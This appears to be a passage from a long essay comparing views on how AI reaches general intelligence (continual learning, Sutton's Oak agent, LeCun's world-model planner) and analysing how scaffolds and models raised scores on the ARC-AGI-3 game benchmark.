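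If Sutskever is right, storing experience permanently will not be enough, because models will also have to learn more from each experience. Greenblatt made a similar point about sample efficiency, but he expected steady improvement, whereas Sutskever saw a fundamental problem. The market for training environments fits Sutskever's claim fairly well, since laboratories would need far fewer environments if practice in one carried over easily to the next. But it would also fit Greenblatt's milder version.

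### What copies could learn from one another

Patel's view is compatible with building on existing models. He read the reasoning that models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote out in 2025 and concluded that it was real. He also said that "baby general intelligence" was the best explanation of what Claude Code could do. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to such models, but he expected developers to find one gradually, as they had with in-context learning, which they were still improving five years after GPT-3.

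Patel expected learning on the job to have a very large effect once it worked well, because developers can copy software. Thousands of copies of one model could do different jobs and merge what they learned, so that a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. A thousand copies of the invoice assistant would gather about 83 years of experience in a month. Patel thought such a system might become a superintelligence quite quickly, even if nobody improved its algorithms again. Millidge suggested to him that the copies' learning could be merged by training a central model from time to time on what specialised agents bring back from their jobs.

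Patel has since described several limits on this. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth would probably see nothing important that the others had missed. By August 2026 he had also noted that merging many separately trained copies may be harder than updating one customer's copy, and that a malicious user could try to plant something harmful in the shared model. Some companies may refuse to let a supplier train on their work at all.

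Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, more than three thousand times as many. A model that learned as efficiently as a person, with as little computation, would therefore be vastly superhuman almost at once. If efficient learning needs much more computation than the brain uses, progress could be a lot slower.

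This claim also conflicts somewhat with the macrophage story. Patel says jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one workplace, but that is the knowledge least worth sharing. Harlow's €200 freight limit, for example, is useless to another company. Skill at spotting forged invoices would transfer, and a thousand copies might see more forgeries in a month than a clerk sees in a career. Shared learning could plausibly produce a superb general accountant, but each copy would still need time to learn how a particular office works.

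### Patel's change of mind in 2026

In August 2026 Patel still thought that an AI could not do whole jobs as well as a person if all it could do was leave itself notes. Three months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. He now thought that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that automated research would then bring very fast progress in everything else.

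Patel had rejected this route in December 2025 because he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover the algorithm for AGI, which people had been seeking for the better part of a century. AI's progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. By November 2026, AI had settled hundreds of important open questions, including a Millennium Prize problem that took 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits these models even better than mathematics does, because laboratories mostly want methods that measurably work and care little about theory for its own sake. He also cites METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR found that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks at twice the previous year's rate, and that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

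The mathematics weakens Patel's old argument, because it shows that a model can make major discoveries without learning on the job. It is less of a problem for Sutskever, who compared models with people. A model gets far more practice at mathematics than any mathematician does, so its success there doesn't show that it learns as much from each example as a mathematician does.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still maintains that present models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. He says that they are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". But he no longer thinks that models must learn on the job before progress can become explosive. He now expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and to end in systems that are general in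 the way people are.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had made nearly the same argument in reply to Patel's first essay. He wrote that once AI could outdo the best programmers, research would speed up so much that flexible learning would arrive years sooner than seemed likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought that many of those revising their forecasts that November should have done so months earlier, but worried that some were now overreacting.

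The new argument depends on whether automated researchers can measure the ability they are trying to improve. Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the work in making AGI lies in turning vague ideas into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel suggested timing how long an AI takes to master a video game it has never seen, or checking whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that good learning methods tend to spread beyond their first use. His example was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which its inventors built for translation.

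A new video game is a good test of fast learning, and an automated researcher could run thousands of trials in a week. Patel's original example, an AI editor that learns a client's taste over six months, would take about six months to test, and only the client could judge the result. An automated researcher would therefore have to rely mostly on quicker tests to improve this kind of learning, and nobody yet knows how much of the improvement would carry over to work like the editor's.

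## The view that a language model is the wrong foundation

Patel expects developers to add learning to the language models they already have. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, thinks developers should start again with an agent that learns from its own experience. Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, also rejects language models as a foundation, but his main concern is planning. He thinks an agent that plans needs a model of the world that predicts the results of its actions. Sutton could be right about learning even if LeCun is wrong about planning, and vice versa.

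### Imitation and experience

In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked what language models were missing. Sutton answered that they learn from the wrong material. Their training text records what people said and did, so a model learns what a person would say next, whereas an animal learns from what follows its own actions. Sutton's test is whether an agent changes when something happens that it didn't predict. A language model can guess how a supplier will answer an email, but if the supplier answers differently, its weights don't change.

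Patel objected that models do adjust within their context window, as when one drops a failing approach to a mathematics problem and tries another. Sutton did not accept this. They seem to differ partly over how lasting a change must be to count. A good note can keep the invoice assistant from repeating a wrong guess about freight, but it does not change the network that made the guess.

Sutton also says that language models have no goal, and that without one there is no right or wrong thing to say. This criticism applies less well to models with reasoning training, which rewards correct answers, than to models trained only to predict text. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that these models have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought mathematics was a special case because it consists of working out the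 consequences of known assumptions, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned."

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton says people have to learn on the job because nobody could have taught them everything beforehand. He and his former student Khurram Javed call this the big world hypothesis. Javed stated it more exactly in a 2023 talk at Amii, Alberta's machine intelligence institute. For many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best way to act, however much data it has. It does better to keep adjusting an approximate solution to its current situation, which researchers call tracking.

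Suppose the invoice assistant has room for 1,000 rules, and the country has 50,000 suppliers with five habits each. It can't store all 250,000 habits, so if its rules are fixed, they have to work tolerably for the average supplier. If it keeps learning, it can use all 1,000 rules for the habits of the 200 suppliers it deals with this month, and replace them as the suppliers change.

The hypothesis also makes Sutton distrust simulators. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix … is 'a big mistake'* (2026) reports his objections to training on synthetic data, meaning examples that a model or simulator generates. He argues that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world, and that somebody has to choose what to generate, which brings human judgement back in. The same objection seems to apply to the training environments that laboratories buy. As The Next Web points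 out, it is weakest for mathematics and programming, where a checker can mark the answers, and Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens. An invoice involves both kinds of problem, since a program can generate endless sums to check but can't generate this manager's opinion of a late delivery charge.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tried to make the idea mathematical in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a program running inside its environment, whereas researchers usually treat the two as separate. They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. Some patterns in the grid can act as a computer. An agent inside such a world is always smaller than the world, so extra capacity never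 removes the limit.

They then give the agent an objective called interactivity, under which its behaviour should grow more complex while remaining predictable from its past. In practice, they measure how much lower the agent's prediction error is than that of a copy that has stopped learning. Any agent that stops learning is suboptimal on this objective.

That result depends heavily on the choice of objective. An agent that has stopped learning will score zero on a measure of the benefit of continued learning. An employer cares whether the invoices get paid, and a large fixed model might do that well enough if the firm's suppliers seldom change. The experiments pose more of a problem for current methods. Deep nonlinear networks, the family that includes language models, struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks, which can represent far less, sustained more of it as they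 grew. This supports Sutton's criticism of deep learning, at least on a synthetic problem designed to test it.

Even if the world is too big to learn in advance, the learning need not happen in the weights. The LessWrong discussion *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* includes the argument that a whole system can keep learning even if its language model never changes. An assistant with a fixed model and well-kept notes could track its suppliers too. Sutton expects the information to go into the weights, but the size of the world doesn't rule out notes, so he needs evidence that they fail.

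### What Oak Lab is building

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left John Carmack's Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* describes the lab's goal as a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. They hope to build it within five to ten years.

Sutton's basic agent has four parts. Perception works out what situation the agent is in, and a policy chooses what to do. A value function estimates how well things are going, and a transition model predicts what each action will lead to. The value function lets the agent learn from a distant reward through temporal-difference learning. If a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, takes a piece and then estimates it at 70%, the 20-point rise immediately reinforces the move. Sutton thinks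 this could also work for a founder whose company takes ten years to pay off, with each sign of progress rewarding the steps that led to it.

The Oak architecture adds a way for the agent to build its own abstractions. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists five steps, which could look like this for an agent that handles invoices:

1. It constructs a feature, such as "this invoice matches its purchase order".
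2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns a way of doing so, perhaps by asking the supplier for a corrected invoice.
4. It learns what to expect from this: a correction takes two days and arrives nine times in ten.
5. It plans with that knowledge, treating "get a correction" as a single step in closing the month's accounts.

The agent can then build further features on top of these. It would eventually plan in large steps, as people do, without anyone having specified the steps.

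Oak also gives each weight its own learning rate. In the simplest predictor, ordinary training changes a weight wᵢ by α × error × xᵢ, where xᵢ is the weight's input and α is a learning rate shared by all the weights. Sutton's older algorithm, IDBD, replaces α with a separate αᵢ for each weight. It raises αᵢ when successive corrections to the weight go in the same direction and lowers it when they cancel out. An agent predicting late deliveries would therefore learn quickly from a supplier's record and come to ignore irrelevant inputs such as the colour of the letterhead. The Next Web reports that NetworkIDBD, Oak Lab's new version for neural networks, learned the real pattern in tests where the standard method fitted the noise. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the lab's algorithms do this without storing or replaying data, which accounts for much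 of the hoped-for energy saving.

Even with a better learning rule, a working agent would still be a long way off. According to the blogger galtay's notes on one of Sutton's talks, Sutton said that some parts of Oak seemed done and others would be if continual deep learning worked, but that for at least one part he had lots of ideas and no specific proposal. He is confident about the learning problem, and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backpropagation algorithm.

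Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) quotes Sutton's estimate that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The figure is an impression, not a measurement, and is fairly generous compared with his remark a year earlier that language is "just a small veneer on the surface" of what people share with other animals. He thinks an agent has to begin with a goal and its own experience, and that language models are "starting in the wrong place", so his estimate doesn't mean that developers have done a quarter of the work.

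### Could experience start from a language model?

Patel asked several times why developers couldn't train a language model first and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton admitted that nothing in principle rules this out. His objection comes from the history he described in *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay on how methods that build in human knowledge tend to lose eventually to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He suggested that researchers get attached to the human knowledge and others overtake them. One of his examples is AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games and surpassed AlphaGo, which had learned partly from them.

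But Go is a favourable example for Sutton, because it has exact rules and a program can play itself millions of times at no risk. An agent that began with no human knowledge might have to make thousands of bad payments before it was any use to a finance department. Imitating people gets an agent to that point with fewer mistakes. Sutton's answer is that one agent could learn about the world once, and every later agent could start from a copy of it.

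They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely. Young hunters copy their elders and make small changes. Sutton agreed but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error, and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. Squirrels show that learning from experience doesn't require language, but much of what an AI would have to learn to match people, such as bookkeeping, is the sort of thing people learn from each other.

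In a later essay, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are complementary. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a similar case. He compares language models to ghosts distilled from human writing rather than to animals, and considers them a legitimate path of their own.

The strongest evidence for starting from a language model came after that interview. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs and therefore cannot make real discoveries. Within months, AI had settled the open mathematical questions that changed Patel's forecast, which refutes Sutton's general claim. It does not refute his narrower claim about the empirical world, because he had already treated mathematics as a separate case.

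### LeCun's six modules

LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an alternative design, for an agent that works out what its actions will do before it takes them. The right-hand column below applies the design to a robot putting a cup on a shelf.

| Module | What it does | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Where the cup, shelf and arm are |
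| World model | Predicts the states that proposed actions would lead to | Where the cup will be if the arm grips and lifts |
| Cost | Gives each state a number for how bad it is | Distance from the shelf, plus wasted energy |
| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions and improves them | A series of arm movements |
| Short-term memory | Keeps current and predicted states with their costs | The last few positions and the planned ones |
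| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task | Makes the cup and shelf matter, and the wallpaper not |

Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) explain the two parts of the cost module. The first, the intrinsic cost, is fixed and holds the agent's basic drives. The second, a trainable critic, predicts future intrinsic cost so that the agent can avoid bad outcomes. The critic does roughly the same job as Sutton's value function, with the sign reversed.

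To plan, the agent starts from its estimate of the current state, s₀. For a proposed series of actions a₀, a₁, …, the world model predicts each next state from the one before, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), and the cost module adds up the costs along the way. The actor then adjusts the actions to lower the total until it finds no further improvement. The agent carries out only the first action, looks again and makes a new plan, much as an engineer's control system does.

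Suppose the cup is 10 cm from its place and the robot has two movements left. Let the cost be the square of the distance remaining at the end, plus a tenth of the square of each movement for the energy used. Staying still has a cost of 100. Two movements of 3 cm leave 4 cm remaining, for a cost of 17.8. Two of 4.8 cm bring the cost down to about 4.8, but two of 5 cm raise it to 5, because the extra movement adds more for energy than it removes for distance. The actor doesn't have to try all these. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the cost is differentiable, so the agent can calculate which way to adjust each movement. For choices with nothing in between, such as whether to phone a supplier, it has to search through the options instead.

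The invoice assistant plans in text, using one model to propose actions, predict their results and judge those results. LeCun's design gives these tasks to separate modules. He has also long argued that errors accumulate when a model produces an answer token by token, whereas a planner can revise an entire sequence before acting.

### Predicting in an abstract space

The hard part is obtaining the world model. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. A model that tries to predict a car's approach to a junction pixel by pixel will use most of its capacity on details such as leaves and reflections. LeCun therefore proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which one network, the encoder, turns each observation into a shorter list of numbers that can leave out the leaves and keep the car's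 speed. A second network then predicts the list for the future observation from the list for the present one.

Training can go wrong if the encoder gives the same numbers for every scene, because the predictions will always be right but the model will be useless. Training therefore also has to reward the encoder for keeping information about the scene. LeCun wants several such models stacked in levels, with the higher ones representing slower and more general changes. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* explains that this would let the same model handle both long-term plans and quick local decisions.

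LeCun and Sutton differ on how a machine should get most of its knowledge. In slides from April 2022, LeCun compared learning to a cake. Predicting missing parts of the input, such as future video frames, is the sponge and supplies millions of bits per example, while reinforcement learning is the cherry and occasionally supplies a few bits. When Patel made a similar point, Sutton replied that an agent learns from all its sensations, and that reward is a small but crucial part of them. Both want an agent that predicts the results of its actions, so their views are closer than the cake comparison suggests. But LeCun's agent can learn a great deal by watching other people's videos, which Sutton would not count as the agent's own experience.

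LeCun's group at Meta produced its best-known result, the model V-JEPA 2, in June 2025. The group trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and move objects, planning how to reach a goal shown in a picture. The model had no training data from either laboratory. This is good evidence that a planner can use an abstract world model learned mostly from video. However, the tasks were short, and for picking up and placing an object the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages. People were still doing the higher-level planning that LeCun wants the upper levels to do. LeCun has since left Meta and, according to The Next Web, "bet $1bn on world models rather than bigger chatbots".

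### Whether language models already have world models

Defenders of language models reply that a network can't predict so much text about the world without modelling the world. Patel told Sutton that language models were the best world models anyone had made. A 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues gives this argument some support on a small scale. They trained a network of the same type only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board, and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they edited that activity to change a piece, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which suggests that tracking the board helped it predict moves. Larger language models can also write down a model of a situation when they need one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, has kept symbolic notes while playing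 unfamiliar games.

Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so a model that succeeds there could still fail in a kitchen or an accounts department. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) also use case studies from philosophy to argue that having a world model isn't enough to show that an AI understands things as people do. Their caution about the word "understand" is reasonable, but a planner only needs predictions accurate enough to act on.

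The two sides accept different evidence. Patel counts what models can do, such as solving unfamiliar problems or writing better-designed software than they used to. Sutton doubts that solving such problems proves much, because nobody knows exactly what was in the training data, and a problem with only one right answer doesn't show whether a model generalises well when several answers fit. He wants to see an agent predict what the world will do next and change when its prediction is wrong. LeCun wants a model to predict the effects of actions well enough for a planner to use the predictions, including for actions in the physical world, where there is little text to learn from.

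One experiment could meet most of these demands. Researchers could put a language-model agent and a JEPA planner in a setting new to both, record each one's prediction before every action, and change a rule halfway through without warning. They could then count how many actions each needs before its predictions are right again. A language-model agent that recovered quickly would have passed Sutton's test of surprise, except that its weights would not have changed.

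### Where the three views part

The three views disagree on five points that experiments can address.

| Question | A strong model with added parts is enough | Models must first learn on the job | A language model is the wrong foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a scaffold add? | A great deal, because memory, planning and self-checking improve one another | Useful help, but not the ability to do a whole job | Little that matters, since the model underneath still learned by imitation |
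| Can notes replace learning? | Yes for many jobs, if the records are good and the context window is long enough | No, because some skills come only with practice | Sutton: no, experience belongs in the weights |
| Can a deployed model update its weights safely? | Perhaps, but it may not have to | Probably, with gradual progress; merging many copies is harder | Sutton: yes, with new learning methods |
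| Does planning need its own component? | No, the model can plan in text when the scaffold asks it to | Not the main gap | LeCun: yes, a world model and a cost to minimise; Sutton's agent has a transition model too |
| Does success on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones? | Amodei is almost sure that it does | Sutskever doubts that models generalise well enough; Patel now expects automated research to close the gap | Sutton: success in mathematics says little about the empirical world |

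## How much a scaffold adds in unfamiliar games

Researchers can measure what a scaffold adds by running one model on the same tasks with different software around it. The tasks should be new to the model, because notes and plans help little with tasks it has already learned. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, suits this purpose fairly well. It consists of 135 small video games without instructions, and the foundation has published only 25 of them.

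### Learning a game without instructions

Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They relied on what nearly everyone knows, for example that objects persist and can bump into each other. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine the rules of earlier ones.

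The game cd82, for example, has a bucket, some paint and a target pattern at the top left. By trying the keys, the player finds that one turns the bucket and another dips it. The player then has to work out that the bucket's direction decides where the paint goes, and to infer, without being told, that the goal is to copy the pattern. The player can plan the turns and dips that will reproduce the pattern only after working out all of this. ARC Prize calls these four abilities exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning.

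For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public played games at a test centre in San Francisco, with one attempt per game. ARC Prize calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning only that at least two people finished each one. Players reached the end in 145 of the 342 recorded attempts at the public games, or 42%. Everyone who tried r11l, the easiest game, finished it, compared with eight of 11 people for cd82 and two of 14 for bp35.

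The score rewards players for finishing levels in few actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the baseline *h* for a level as the number of actions that the median successful player needed. An AI that finishes the level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1.15. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and taking ten times as many scores 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking, taking notes and running code don't lower the score.

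A perfect score requires matching a typical successful player in every game, which is a much higher standard than ordinary human performance. OpenAI estimated from the public games' logs that the average tester scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

### What went wrong in the spring

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, shows that the next models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%. ARC Prize had coding agents compare the models' reasoning in 160 replays with a written strategy for each game, and people checked the findings. Three kinds of failure kept coming up.

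Most often, a model identified what an action did without working out how to use it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed another key applying the paint. It never combined the two to copy the target, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for games from their training data. GPT-5.5 took cd82 for a game about sand or flooding, and ls20 for Breakout. It then wasted actions on moves that made sense only in the familiar games.

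A model could also win a level with a wrong theory of how it worked. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the forgiving first level in 37 actions, on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus's plan was to "click each target to fill it", and it never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game. The first of seven levels carries 1/28 of the total weight, so even finishing it at human speed would have earned only 3.6%.

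OpenAI later blamed part of this confusion on the test setup. ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from past moves and brief notes. It could easily win a level and then lose the reasoning that explained why. But the lost reasoning can't explain all of the confusion, because Opus 4.7 carried its false idea about clicking from one level to the next.

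### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose very quickly from July. The dates and the November scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't specify which setup produced those scores. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and compacts long histories.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Setup |
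|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Unspecified |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Unspecified |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Unspecified |

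The rise did not extend to smaller models. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.6% in November.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and could have trained it on similar games. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, and found a much smaller gain over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

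Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. So the gain seems partly general and partly specific to this style of game, and nobody outside Anthropic can say in what proportion. The same doubt applies to later models, which had more time to benefit from practice on such games.

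### One model, two setups

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* contains the most useful comparison because only the setup changes. The model stays the same, and so does its reasoning effort, a setting for how much it reasons before it acts. All these runs used games from the semi-private set, which ARC Prize keeps for testing models through their developers' servers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
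|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. Astra with its reasoning set to "none" scored 34 points higher in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper, because the model did not have to keep working out what it already knew. At high effort, the run cost about $18,800, compared with $40,700 in the Standard harness.

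The "none" row suggests that preserving private reasoning doesn't explain all of the adapter's gain. If that setting really turned private reasoning off, the adapter had none to preserve, and most of the 61.5-point gain must have come from how it handled the game's history. The lack of private reasoning at "none" might also explain why the score dips at "low" in the Standard harness. At "none", the model would do all its thinking in its visible reply and could carry it forward, whereas at "low" it would do a little in private and lose it. This is only a plausible reading, because ARC Prize did not test the adapter's two features separately.

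Changing the model raised the score more than changing the scaffold, or harness, did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so changing only the model added 55 points. Changing the harness as well added another 37.

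A July experiment by OpenAI lets us check the other order, with the setup improved first and the model second. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, keeping its reasoning between actions and using compaction instead of a rolling window that dropped the oldest messages. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about one-sixth as many output tokens. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Moving from that result to Astra's 98.6% adds about 60 points, which probably understates the difference between the models because the public games are easier than the semi-private ones. In either order, the stronger model added more than the better setup.

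The weaker model also gained less from essentially the same help: Sol gained 25 points, while Astra gained between 36 and 80. It is fairer to compare runs that started from similar scores. Astra at low effort rose from 17.5% to 98.0%, while Sol rose from 13.3% to only 38.3%, which is below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Preserved reasoning seems to help most when the model's reasoning is already good.

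Whether the adapter counts as an addition depends partly on the definition. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and uses the same settings in its own products, so the Standard harness removes something the model normally has. A person who forgot every thought after each move, apart from a few notes, would also play badly. François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for the benchmark, but rules out software custom-made for the games. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups.

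### Astra's notes and programs

In the Standard harness, Astra had to choose what to write down, and it invented a compact shorthand for its notes as it played. In s5i5, a game with mechanisms that rotate and change length, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts to move. Another note matched each control to its position on the screen. In wa30, it recorded the turn, its coordinates, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but considered Astra's unusually precise and dense.

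These notes amount to a small model of the game in text. In the spring, models often saw what a key did but failed to turn it into a rule, whereas Astra wrote down the rule and planned with it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that AI would still need more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

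ARC Prize also let Astra write and run programs in a scaffold called PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then another to deal with guards when they appeared, and a third to predict the patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened on the board. These programs are close to the planner LeCun wants, except that the language model wrote them from scratch during the game. The human testers had no programming tools or scratch pads, so ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together.

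### What a complete record adds

Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University built PRO-LONG, a scaffold with a very simple memory. It adds every board, action and result to a text file, along with the agent's short plans. Unlike the invoice assistant, it never summarises what it records, so no detail is lost. The agent searches the file by writing code, for example to find every action after which the score went up.

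In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this setup with the same coding agent without the log. Both versions could run programs and save their own notes. With at most 500 actions per game, the log raised scores by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points across GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, so the gain here was similar for weaker and stronger models. They also varied the tools for GPT-5.5.

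| What GPT-5.5 had | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| All tools, no log | 24.0% |
| The log, but only the ability to read files | 23.1% |
| The log and text search | 27.2% |
| The log, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| The log and all tools | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than one with every tool but no log. The log became valuable once the agent could write programs to analyse it, which fits Herd's claim that components strengthen one another. This doesn't quite prove the claim, because we would also want the score of an agent with neither the log nor the tools, to see whether adding both raises the score by more than the sum of the gains from adding each alone.

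The agent's own notes mattered little once it had the log. When Fox and colleagues deleted its other files after every step, its score barely changed, while the agent without a log lost about four points. They also cut the amount of text GPT-5.5 could hold before compaction from 244,000 tokens to 64,000. The score stayed about the same with the log but fell without it. A long context window is therefore less important if the agent can find what it needs in a complete record.

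The log helped more in some games than in others. In cd82, the current board shows almost everything the player needs, and GPT-5.5 did well with or without the log. It had misread the same game in ARC Prize's spring analysis. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 wrote a simulation of the game and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

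GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on ARC Prize's private games, compared with 41.2% on the public games when it had coding tools and a better-kept history. Those two additions probably account for most of the difference, and the log then added another 17 points. The public games are easier, but Sol scored 7.8% on the private games and 13.3% on the public ones, which suggests that easier games explain only a small part of GPT-5.5's higher score.

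Some of the more spectacular claims are hard to interpret because the public games are easier and anyone can study them. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score, which Opus 5 got with a scaffold based on PRO-LONG, with the model's official 30.2%. But the 99.95% comes from 25 games, apparently the public ones, while the official score comes from the private ones. ARC Prize never uses public scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that replays human solutions and gets 100% on every public game.

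A scaffold that works on one game can also fail on another. In tests for the technical report *ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of the game tr87 by itself and 97.1% with an early scaffold from the Duke group. On bp35, the game that only two people finished, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. ARC Prize took this as evidence that specially built scaffolds are a poor measure of general intelligence. The Provider Adapter provides better evidence about general intelligence, because it worked on private games and contains no strategy for playing them.

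### Beyond the puzzle grid

Fox and colleagues also tested PRO-LONG on NetHack, a dungeon game from the 1980s. NetHack is difficult for a different reason. A model probably knows the rules from its training, but it may have to survive for more than 10,000 actions, and death ends the game for good. The score is an estimate of how often people who get that far go on to win. The log helped only modestly in a first game. When it was kept across five successive games, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log.

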